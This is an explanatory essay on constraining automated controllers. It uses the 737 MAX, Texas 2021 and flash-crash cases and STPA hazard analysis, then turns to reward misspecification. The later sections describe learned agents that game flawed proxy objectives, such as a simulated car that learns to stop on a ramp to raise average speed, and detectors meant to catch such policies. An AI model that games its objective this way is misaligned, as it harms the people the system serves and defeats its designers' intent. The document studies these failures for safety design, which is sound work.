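It is still easy to underestimate the maximum damage a system could cause. For a program that controls cooling at a nuclear plant, one person might count only a lost day of production, because there is a backup. Another might assume that the backup fails too and count the loss of the core, and a third might consider a containment failure. Williams and Yampolskiy had trouble even with a robot vacuum cleaner. They put its maximum damage at a few hundred dollars, then added a footnote about a similar robot that became so tangled in the hair of someone sleeping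 on the floor that paramedics had to free the person.

**Whether a person can step in.** The framework breaks this into four parts:

- *Time delay* is how long the program's output takes to have a significant effect. An order of magnitude is enough, such as seconds or hours.
- *Observability* is how easily people can see the relevant state of the system, from 0 for a black box to 5.
- *Human attention* is how much time an operator spends on the program when nothing seems wrong, or how long passes between checks.
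- *Correctability* is how well an operator can deal with a failure after finding it, again from 0 to 5. It is high if people can switch the program off without disruption, or if a backup can take over quickly.

A high score on one of these can't make up for a very low score on another. The signal controller is highly correctable, but its effect on pedestrians is almost impossible to observe, so the engineer has no reason to correct it. If somebody visits the junction only once a week, pedestrians may face an endless red light for a week. Designers also need to ask whether people can reverse an action's effects as well as the action itself.

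If the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend monitoring the program with a separate component or procedure, unless the program's effects are trivial. If correctability is low and the system cannot go offline, they recommend keeping a backup that does not use AI.

**How far the effects spread.** This part of the framework borrows from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are tightly coupled and have complex interactions. A system is tightly coupled when many parts depend on each other and a fault in one quickly affects the rest. Interactions are complex when they produce sudden effects that operators cannot easily foresee or follow.

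Williams and Yampolskiy turn this into a table of accident risk. Tightly coupled systems with complex interactions, such as nuclear plants, have the highest rating, "catastrophic". Tightly coupled systems with simple interactions, such as dams and railways, are rated medium, and loosely coupled systems with simple interactions, such as most manufacturing, are rated low. The three-bus grid is tightly coupled because the power from a failed line moves to the other lines before any operator can respond.

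A program's rating can change even when its code doesn't. A mistake by a traffic controller at one isolated junction affects little else. When the city connects the controller to a whole district, each signal affects the queues at neighbouring junctions, and a mistake can spread along several roads and back again. The city should therefore reconsider the controller's authority each time it extends the system, rather than assume that a good record at one junction justifies the same rating everywhere.

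These ratings are judgements, which Williams and Yampolskiy support with case studies, including one of the fictional computer HAL 9000. Their advice to add centralised control around the AI where accident risk is medium or higher also conflicts with the theory behind it, because by their own account centralisation reduces complexity but tightens coupling. The framework is more useful as a list of things to check than as a way to calculate a safe level of authority.

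### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what can happen when designers give a program more authority without adding the safeguards it then needs. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. A plane can stall if this angle gets too steep. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

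The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped investigate both crashes. Its 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes the rule MCAS followed. If a pilot was flying manually with the flaps fully retracted, and the angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. When the angle fell again, it moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If they did so and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

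The plane had two sensors for the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the condition for acting would stay true however far the nose dropped. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report*, prepared by its majority staff, cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

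In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The limit applied to each activation, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser much further.

Boeing's engineers had noticed the main weaknesses of MCAS. In December 2015, one asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot's attempts to trim the plane, another engineer wrote that a pilot who fought it could end up badly out of trim over time, but did not consider this a safety issue. Participants in a review meeting that month discussed false sensor readings and concluded that no redesign was needed.

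Boeing had already built a more restricted version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. According to the House Transportation Committee, that version moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to lower the nose. It received data from at least two sensors, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick. Giving MCAS more authority on the 737 MAX was therefore a design choice.

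On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots corrected it, and MCAS pushed again. It did this more than 20 times in one six-minute period. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

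MCAS was a fixed rule that engineers wrote by hand, not machine learning, so the crashes are not evidence of how often learned systems fail. It was not an optimiser either, since it did not search for anything and had no score to improve. The crashes also had other causes. The investigators criticised the regulator's oversight, for example, and Indonesia's final report found that the airline and the pilots had contributed to the Lion Air crash.

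Even so, any automatic system can have the same faults in its specification. The instructions for MCAS did not require it to compare the two sensors, stop after a certain number of activations or limit the total movement. A learned controller could have the same omissions, and they would be harder to find because its policy may be a neural network that nobody can read line by line. The omissions in MCAS mattered only when a sensor failed, whereas an optimiser can find and use such a gap while everything is working, if doing so improves its score.

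### Why a human supervisor is a weak safeguard

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight. It therefore classified such an activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the House Transportation Committee, this rating was too low to require redundant features such as a second sensor. Boeing thus relied on pilots in place of protection that engineers could have built in.

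The assumption about how fast pilots would respond was very demanding. The committee says Boeing expected a response within four seconds. Indonesia's investigators put the figure at three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Boeing took its assumptions from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. An international panel that reviewed the plane's certification found no studies to support the guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times.

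Boeing had some evidence from a flight simulator. In tests that an engineer described in November 2012, one pilot, working well with a colleague, recognised an unwanted stabiliser movement and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Two pilots are far too few to estimate how often a crew would be slow, but these were test pilots in a simulator exercise, and one still took more than twice as long as the design allowed. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the committee found no sign that it told the FAA.

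The simulator tests were also easier than the real emergency. Boeing made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor failure that caused the movement on the real flights, so the pilots in the tests did not face the failure's other effects. On the real flights, a false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots' response.

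The investigations differ somewhat on what Boeing tested after it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB says pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator and the hazard classification stayed the same. In Indonesia's account, summarised in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or look at repeated false activations.

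The NTSB compared the pilots' responses on three flights, the two that crashed and the Lion Air plane's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault, and found that none matched Boeing's assumptions. On the earlier flight, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the stabiliser. He reconnected it, saw the problem return, disconnected it again and landed safely. On the next flight, a different crew repeatedly countered MCAS until they lost control. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the plane was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before the crash and that MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more.

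Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to leave the motor disconnected for the rest of the flight. The directive did not prevent the second crash. Better instructions can help a supervisor, but they do not make an out-of-trim plane easy to fly or give the crew more time.

Pilots are in some ways a favourable case because they are highly trained, sit at the controls and have their own lives at stake. People who supervise automatic systems on the ground may watch hundreds of signals or generators, most of which need no attention. Williams and Yampolskiy note that as automation increases, operators pay less attention and understand the system less, which adds to the loss of skill that Dennett warned about.

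Designers can check whether human supervision is realistic by comparing the time between the first visible sign of trouble and serious harm with the time a person needs to prevent that harm. The second includes the time to notice the sign, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out, plus the time the response takes to work. Designers should use slow responses as well as typical ones, measured in tests with all the alarms and distractions of a real failure.

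Suppose a grid program can push a line from its normal load to a dangerous one in six minutes. In drills, operators usually correct the problem in four minutes but sometimes need ten, which would be too late to prevent damage. If the designers halve the speed at which the program can change the load, operators have twelve minutes, which is enough even in the slow cases. If the grid needs the program to act faster than that, the designers should set its limits as if no operator could intervene.

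## Finding the hazards that the constraints must cover

Limiting a program's authority reduces the harm that unnoticed omissions in its instructions can cause. Designers can also find more of the omissions by searching for hazards before they write any constraints. One method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain step by step in their *STPA Handbook*.

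Older methods of hazard analysis look mostly for parts that can break. Leveson and Thomas argue that these methods miss accidents in which every part works as designed. In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device had no exception for cars on ferries, so when customers took the cars aboard and switched off their engines, the ferries' movement triggered it. The cars were stuck on the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

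An optimiser with incomplete instructions can do harm in the same way, so a search for broken parts is unlikely to reveal the problem.

### From losses to hazards

Load shedding, which means disconnecting customers when a power grid runs short, is a useful example because the program that does it has to cause some harm to prevent more. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls. If it stays too low, generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole grid.

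Suppose a utility lets an optimiser choose which circuits to switch off. The optimiser has to shed enough demand to stop the grid frequency from falling, and its objective is to leave as few customers as possible without power.

STPA begins with losses. Analysts list everyone with a stake in the system, what each of them values, and what it would mean to lose it. For the load-shedding controller, the losses include death or injury, loss of electricity and damage to equipment. If the designers of the junction controller had begun this way, they would probably have thought of pedestrians before considering what the loops under the road could measure.

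The next step is to list the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Designers or operators must be able to influence it. Freezing weather can make a long power cut deadly, but it is not a hazard of the controller because they cannot influence the weather. A stuck switch is a possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who list causes this early may overlook others. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in them, since the list should define that word.

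Three hazards are enough for this example:

- The frequency leaves the range in which generators can stay connected.
- Customers go without power for longer than they can safely manage.
- The grid has too little demand left that it can shed automatically in the next emergency.

Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite, for example, that the frequency must stay within the range. They can add a second constraint in case the first fails, requiring the system to detect the deviation and restore the frequency before generators disconnect. At this stage the constraints state what must be true and leave open how to achieve it.

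### Who controls what

Analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and devices give commands to which others. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. Here, a control room tells the program how much demand to shed, the program chooses circuits, and switches connect or disconnect the customers. The program receives the frequency, the demand on each circuit and the position of each switch as feedback.

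Each controller also has a process model, which is Leveson and Thomas's term for the information it holds about what it controls. For this program, that might be a table of the number of customers on each circuit. The diagram makes it easier to spot a controller that lacks the information it needs to act safely. This program has no information about what customers use their electricity for.

### Four ways an action can be unsafe

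According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways. A controller may fail to take a necessary action, or take one that is dangerous in the situation. It may act too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the action has a duration, it may also stop too soon or last too long. Analysts check every action for these possibilities and record the circumstances in which each would be dangerous. They need to record the circumstances because an action such as disconnecting a circuit is dangerous only in some of them.

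| Type of unsafe action | What the controller does | Resulting hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to act | Leaves every circuit on while the frequency falls towards the level at which generators disconnect | Frequency out of range | It must shed enough demand to stop the fall |
| Acts when it should not | Cuts off a gas plant while power stations need its gas | Frequency out of range | It must not cut off gas plants that running power stations depend on |
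| Acts when it should not | Cuts off a hospital or a home with life-support equipment | Outage too long | It must keep these customers connected |
| Acts when it should not | Switches off circuits that the grid is holding back for automatic shedding | Too little reserve | It must leave those circuits alone |
| Does too much | Sheds far more demand than the shortage requires | Frequency out of range | It must not exceed the shortage by more than a set margin |
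| Acts too late | Sheds demand when generators are already about to disconnect | Frequency out of range | It must finish within a set time |
| Acts in the wrong order | Reconnects one group before it cuts off the next, with no supply to spare | Frequency out of range | It must cut off the next group first |
| Stops too soon | Reconnects customers while supply is still short | Frequency out of range | It must wait until there is enough supply |
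| Continues too long | Leaves the same homes without heating through a freezing night | Outage too long | It must restore each circuit within a set time |

The table leaves several numbers to be determined, including how long generators can tolerate a low frequency and how long a home stays warm enough without heating. Leveson and Thomas mark such gaps "TBD", which at least shows that a number is missing.

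Analysts should keep an entry even if the system already has a safeguard against it. An operator might be able to stop the controller from cutting off a hospital, but analysts using STPA consider the worst case, in which the operator doesn't. Boeing instead relied on pilots to correct an unwanted activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX.

The gas plant is especially important if the controller is an optimiser. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant uses 10 MW and counts as one customer, while a suburb that uses the same power has 5,000. The controller will disconnect the plant first, because disconnecting one customer scores much better than disconnecting 5,000. If the plant supplies gas for 50 MW of generation, the shortage will grow by 40 MW, and the controller will search for another large customer to disconnect.

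### How an unsafe action could come about

In the last step of STPA, analysts work backwards from each entry to its possible causes, which Leveson and Thomas call loss scenarios. A controller may give a dangerous command because its hardware fails, its rules are flawed, another controller sends it a bad command, or its process model is wrong. It may also give the right command to a switch that does not respond.

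An error in the process model probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that used conventional software. The software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. But the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, yet the software requirements did not mention it. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was 40 metres above the surface.

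The load-shedding controller could make a similar error with an outdated customer list. If a utility connects a new gas plant and nobody updates the list, the controller may cut off the plant's power even though a constraint forbids it. Somebody must therefore keep the list current, and the controller must have a safe way to treat circuits it has no information about.

### Texas, 2021

In February 2021, load shedding in Texas cut power to gas facilities that supplied power stations. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, describe the events in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

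Extreme cold disabled many power stations and gas wells. At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, began ordering utilities to cut power to some customers. Generators kept failing, and at one point operators had only nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 MW of further generation from disconnecting. The frequency stayed below the critical level for more than four of those minutes. By that evening, ERCOT had ordered cuts totalling 20,000 MW.

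The utilities' plans protected critical customers such as hospitals and police stations. But most of the gas production and processing facilities the investigators surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers. A facility had to notify its utility to get this protection, and an application form said it did not apply to "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. ERCOT decided how much demand to shed but not which circuits to cut, and it did not anticipate that its orders would reduce the gas supply to power stations. A diagram of the control structure could have exposed this gap if it had included the gas facilities.

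The investigators could not tell how much difference the omission made, because the storm was also bringing down power lines and many gas facilities had not been identified as critical. Most of the decline in gas processing had causes other than power outages, which accounted for 15 percent of the decline on 14 February, before any load shedding in this emergency, and 21 percent of a larger decline on 17 February.

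The utilities also struggled to rotate the outages so that no customer was without power for too long. Their plans had assumed much less load shedding. ERCOT had to reserve at least 25 percent of demand for automatic shedding in an emergency, and manual shedding took between 14 and 28 percent. If critical customers used another 30 percent (a made-up figure for illustration), only 45 percent would be available for rotation. Shedding 28 percent would then leave each of those circuits without power for about 15 hours a day. In practice, the utilities had to use some circuits they were supposed to hold in reserve.

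More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

Protecting every gas facility would leave even fewer circuits for rotation. Under a law that Texas passed afterwards, a facility can count as critical only if it is prepared to operate in a weather emergency. This is a better constraint than a blanket exemption, because keeping power on at a plant that has already frozen may do little for the gas supply.

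The Texas case shows how an important constraint can be left out, but people gave the orders there, so it isn't evidence of how often automatic controllers cause such harm. People could also make up for the missing constraint. During the emergency, two transmission operators in a neighbouring grid contacted gas companies and either kept them connected or checked that they had their own generators. Nothing would have led an optimiser without a constraint about gas to do this.

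### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Two US regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs published a joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

Markets were already nervous about Greece's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to regulators' figures quoted by TraderPlanet, which says the sale was a hedge, intended to protect the investor against losses on shares it already held.

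The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the report as quoted in Mother Jones (2010). If other traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in a minute, its target for the next minute would be 1,800. If volume tripled, so would the target. Volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and in normal conditions a busy market can usually absorb more.

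During the crash, high-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to hold the contracts, so the program sold faster when it should have slowed down. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* relays a New York Times report that a sale of this size would usually take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

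Share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, according to the official summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). At about 2:45 p.m., the exchange's safety system paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and its price began to recover. But the pause did not stop some individual shares from falling further, and some trades went through at a penny or less.

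In an STPA table, the selling program's unsafe action would be continuing to sell while the price falls rapidly and there are few buyers. The matching constraint would make the program slow down or stop after a certain drop in price. The program would also need a limit on how fast it could sell, whatever the volume.

The program followed a fixed rule and did not learn or search for better actions, so the crash is not evidence about learned controllers. It is also unclear how much of the crash the program caused, because other automatic traders took part and US authorities later charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market that day. The case does show that a rule that is reasonable in a normal market can cause harm in a stressed one.

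### Burning streets and worn-out turbines

In December 2017, wildfires closed roads in Los Angeles, and police asked drivers not to rely on navigation apps. The apps were directing people to streets with little traffic, including some in neighbourhoods that were on fire. Light traffic is normally a good reason to choose a street, but streets also empty when people flee a fire. The apps needed a constraint that no route may enter an area that is burning or under evacuation, and they needed current information about the fires to follow it.

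A police warning does not show how many drivers the apps sent towards the fires or whether anyone was hurt as a result. The apps also only gave advice, and choosing a fast route does not require a learned controller. But drivers who do not know where the fires are have little reason to reject the advice.

In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021), then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), imagined a deadlier version. A truck blocks a freeway during a fire near Los Angeles, navigation apps send drivers through an evacuated area, and the flames trap them. Arnold and Toner invented this and several other accidents to illustrate how AI systems can fail. They say that most of their scenarios draw on real incidents.

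In another of these invented scenarios, a power company uses a program called OptiVolt to decide how much its plants generate. An early version causes a blackout when somebody accidentally feeds it false data showing a large surplus of electricity. The company fixes this problem by adding a check for obviously wrong data. Then electricity prices soar during a long heat wave, and the new version keeps changing the plants' output to profit from local price differences. Its objective does not include wear on the turbines. In the fifth week, dozens of them fail, and more blackouts follow.

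The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an accident is, but it illustrates how one could happen. Suppose each rapid change in output causes $5,000 of wear. When price differences are small, a change might earn only $500, so the program gains little by making many of them. In the heat wave, each change might earn $4,000, so the program makes as many as it can, although each one loses the company $1,000. The program's instructions had always left out wear, but in ordinary weather it made too few changes for the omission to do much damage.

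An STPA table would list the possibility that the program changes a turbine's output too quickly or too often. Engineers could then limit how quickly and how often the program changes the output, based on what the turbine can withstand.

### What the analysis can miss

Leveson and Thomas write that their four types of unsafe action are "provably complete". This is plausible, since any unsafe action must be a missing command or one that is wrong for the situation, badly timed or of the wrong duration. But analysts who use all four types can still miss a dangerous situation if they don't know, for example, that power stations depend on gas plants and that gas plants depend on electricity.

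They also report that, in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same accident scenarios and many more, at a lower cost. This is encouraging, but they helped develop the method, and the handbook gives few details of the comparisons. The method is still changing. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to work out loss scenarios, intended partly to help new analysts who get stuck and partly to reveal gaps in their work.

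A constraint can sometimes protect against a cause that nobody imagined. In another CSET scenario, a chip factory tells its controller to minimise unplanned stoppages on the packaging line. Through a mechanical flaw nobody knew about, the controller overheats the machines that make the chips, and with no chips to package, the line never has a stoppage. Engineers could not have written a constraint about the unknown flaw, but they could have set a temperature limit for the machines, and a separate cut-off might then have saved the machines. This works only if somebody has thought of overheating as a hazard and a sensor can detect it.

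Problems between controllers are harder to find, because each controller may be safe by itself. Suppose two utilities on the same grid each have a load-shedding program, and the grid is short of 300 MW. Either program alone would fix the shortage by shedding 300 MW, but both detect the falling frequency and each sheds that amount. The grid now has 300 MW too much supply, so the frequency rises. If both programs then reconnect their customers, the shortage returns.

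STPA can reveal this conflict if both programs are in the same diagram. But Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over. This is practical because designers cannot redesign everything around them. However, a utility that follows this advice may leave out its neighbour's controller, just as the car rental company might have left out the ferries. Analysts can reduce the risk by inviting people from outside the boundary to review the diagram. In Texas, an engineer from a gas company could have pointed out that the plant supplying the power stations needed electricity itself.

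Analysts can list losses, hazards and unsafe actions without knowing how a controller makes its decisions, so most of the load-shedding table would be the same for a neural network as for hand-written rules. The last step, explaining why the controller might take one of those actions, is much harder for a learned controller such as a neural network. Analysts can still check its sensors, training data and reward, and use each entry in the table as a test. For instance, they can simulate a shortage in which disconnecting a gas plant gives the best score, and see whether the controller leaves the plant connected.

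## Choosing the objective and checking it

Hazard analysis gives designers a list of things the controller must not do. The objective determines which of the many remaining behaviours the controller adopts. Designers usually have several similar-sounding measures to choose from. People waiting at a junction can fare very differently depending on whether the optimiser is given throughput, average delay or queue length, even though all three seem to describe how well the junction is working.

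### Five measures of one junction

Suppose 1,800 evenly spaced vehicles an hour arrive at the junction on the main road and 60 arrive on the side street. Each vehicle needs 2 seconds of green, so the junction can pass at most 1,800 vehicles an hour from both streets combined. Each time the lights change to the side street and back, a further 10 seconds are lost while one stream clears and the other starts to move.

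With a 90-second cycle, the lights go through 40 cycles an hour and lose 400 seconds, 10 in each cycle. The other 3,200 seconds are enough for 1,600 vehicles. A 180-second cycle loses half as much time and passes 1,700. In general, a cycle of C seconds passes 1,800 × (1 − 10/C) vehicles an hour, so longer cycles pass more. Throughput is highest, at 1,800 vehicles an hour, when the side street never gets a green light, because the junction then loses no time.

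A car from the side street counts as much as any other in this measure. But letting some side-street cars out takes 10 seconds, which is enough time for five cars to pass on the main road, where more are always coming.

The engineers might try average delay instead. A simulator may well calculate it from completed trips, because a trip's total delay can't be calculated until the trip ends. The 60 drivers stuck on the side street never complete their trips, so they are left out of the average. Everybody else drives straight through, so the permanent red gets an average delay of zero, the best possible score.

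| Measure, over the first hour | Side street never served | 180-second cycle | 90-second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles through the junction | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| Average delay, completed trips | 0 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average delay, all vehicles | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Longest queue at the end | 60 vehicles | 160 vehicles | 260 vehicles |
| Longest wait so far | 60 minutes | 5 to 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

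Counting the trapped cars doesn't change the ranking. They wait half an hour each on average, but this adds only about a minute per vehicle when spread over all 1,860. The other two plans cause much more total delay because a long queue builds up on the main road. Ranking the three plans by longest queue gives the same order. An optimiser that could choose any plan would do slightly better on that measure by giving the side street a green light about once an hour, which its residents are unlikely to want. Only the longest wait ranks the permanent red last.

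None of the five measures includes pedestrians. In the 90-second cycle, the side street's traffic needs only 3 seconds of green, and nobody can cross a main road in that time. If people on foot need 15 seconds, the main road loses another 12 seconds in every cycle, and throughput falls from 1,600 vehicles an hour to 1,360. The delays, the queue and the longest wait also get worse, so a shorter crossing time scores better on all five measures.

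The engineers could add pedestrians' waiting time to the objective, but they would then have to decide how much a minute of a pedestrian's waiting counts relative to a minute of a driver's time. If they set the weight too low, the controller will still ignore pedestrians whenever traffic is heavy. If nobody is willing to trade pedestrians' time against drivers', a minimum crossing time should be a constraint instead.

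### Nine flawed objectives

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which describes simulations where more capable agents sometimes did worse on the true objective, sorts mistakes in an objective into three kinds. An objective can give the right things the wrong weights, as when a minute on foot counts for a tenth as much as a minute in a car. It can use the wrong concept, such as throughput when the goal is short waits. Or it can have the wrong scope, as when a city measures speeds only on its highways and the congestion moves to local streets.

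The researchers built nine flawed objectives of these kinds and trained agents on each. For traffic they used Flow, a simulator in which learned policies drive some of the cars and a model of human drivers controls the rest. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, then measured each agent on both the true and the flawed objective.

| True objective | Flaw in the proxy objective | Kind of error | Did the true score fall as networks grew? |
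|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes and gentle acceleration | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No |
| | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
| | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID: low health, economic and political costs | Penalty for illness too small | Weight | No |
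| | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari game: points and smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No |
| Atari game: points | Survival with as little shooting as possible | Concept | No |
| Blood glucose: low expected cost of treatment | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes, without a sudden shift |

The true score fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Only one of the four errors of weight lowered the true score, compared with three of the four errors of concept. Nine hand-built examples are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer. One of the errors of weight that seemed harmless, in the Atari game, also lowered the true score when the agent trained for longer.

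The car that stops on the ramp is the example in the third row. Stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, every car slows to 20 metres a second, so the average is 20. If it stops, the other 19 can drive at 25, and the average is 23.75 even though one car isn't moving. Smaller networks merged the car and slowed the others slightly, while larger ones learned to stop it, so engineers need to repeat their tests after every upgrade.

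In the COVID simulation, an agent tightened or relaxed social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness could cause unrest. In the glucose simulation, agents with larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more, even after subtracting the savings from the emergency visits it prevented.

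Some people would be happy with either result. A patient who can easily afford insulin would probably choose the lower risk, and some health officials would gladly accept the political damage. The researchers picked the true objective in both cases, so the experiments show that optimising one reasonable goal can sacrifice another, but not which goal is right. The stopped car is a clearer failure, since hardly anyone would want to be in it.

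### Why a good correlation is not enough

A bad proxy can still usually rise and fall with the true objective, so checking for correlation may not catch it. The researchers ran each policy 30 times and compared its proxy and true scores. The scores correlated positively in nearly every case, including several in which training on the proxy lowered the true score. The correlation was weaker after training than near the start, but still high.

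A correlation describes the situations that a policy gets into, and training changes the policy. At a junction where engineers choose sensible timings, throughput and short waits probably go together, because a badly set signal worsens both. The data would contain no example of a permanent red, so engineers could not learn from it how the two measures diverge in that case. The stopped car was the only case with a negative correlation, so this check would have caught the best-known example and missed most of the others.

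Another approach is to look for strange behaviour. The designer starts with a policy that people have checked and found acceptable, if not brilliant. A detector compares this trusted policy's choices with those of a new policy in the same situations and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Nobody has to measure the true objective, which is useful in traffic or public health, where people may observe it only occasionally.

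*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested three simple detectors on five tasks. The score was the chance that a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as stranger than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. Two detectors, which averaged the differences over a run, scored 89 percent on a highway bottleneck but only 45 and 59.5 percent on the COVID task. The third, which measured how widely the differences varied, scored 88 percent on COVID but only 57 percent on the merge where the objective measured speed over too small an area.

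These figures are also imprecise. One task had seven bad policies and three good ones, which makes only 21 pairs to compare, and a single researcher labelled them all. Even with a much better detector, someone would still have to look at what a policy does, because it can differ from the trusted one by being better.

*Correlated Proxies*, which reproduced the stopped car in 2024, bases its definition of reward hacking on the problem with correlations. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true objective under some ordinary policy. Hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and leaves people worse off than the ordinary policy did. The question is then how far the controller may depart from the behaviour on which people judged the measure, rather than whether the measure is good. The paper proposes penalising the controller for straying too far from that behaviour,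 which works much like a constraint.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Engineers preparing a real trial also had to design against much the same behaviour as that of the stopped car. They wanted to save fuel by smoothing the waves of braking that travel backwards through heavy traffic. When one driver brakes, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and some way back the cars come to a halt for no visible reason. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave, which also helps the drivers behind it.

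Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such controller for Interstate 24 near Nashville. They note that a car can minimise fuel use and acceleration by stopping, or by keeping an unreasonable distance from the car in front. A stopped car has zero acceleration, and an objective with only those two terms does not reward the car for travelling any distance.

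Their reward subtracts four penalties at each step of the simulation:

- 0.06 times the average fuel use of the automated car and the 24 simulated human drivers behind it
- 0.02 times the square of the car's acceleration
- 0.6 if the gap to the car in front is outside set limits
- 0.005 times that gap in seconds, when the car is moving and the gap is over 10 metres

The first penalty includes the cars behind because the aim was to cut the traffic's total fuel use. If it counted only the automated car, the policy could save that car's fuel by making other cars use more.

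The third penalty discourages stopping, since the fourth is zero when the car is at a standstill. If the car stops and the vehicle in front drives on at 30 metres a second, the gap passes the upper limit of 120 metres in about four seconds. From then on, the third penalty subtracts 0.6 at every step, which is 20 times the fourth penalty at a gap of six seconds. Fixed rules outside the policy also make the car accelerate when the gap gets too large and brake when it gets too small.

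In simulations of 200 vehicles where drivers could change lanes and 4 percent of the vehicles used the controller, average miles per gallon rose by 6 to 15 percent. The largest gain came in heavy stop-and-go traffic, where about 5 percent fewer vehicles got through. Larger gaps generally saved more fuel but let fewer vehicles pass. Adding terms to the reward had removed the absurd answer, but the designers still had to choose between saving fuel and letting more vehicles through.

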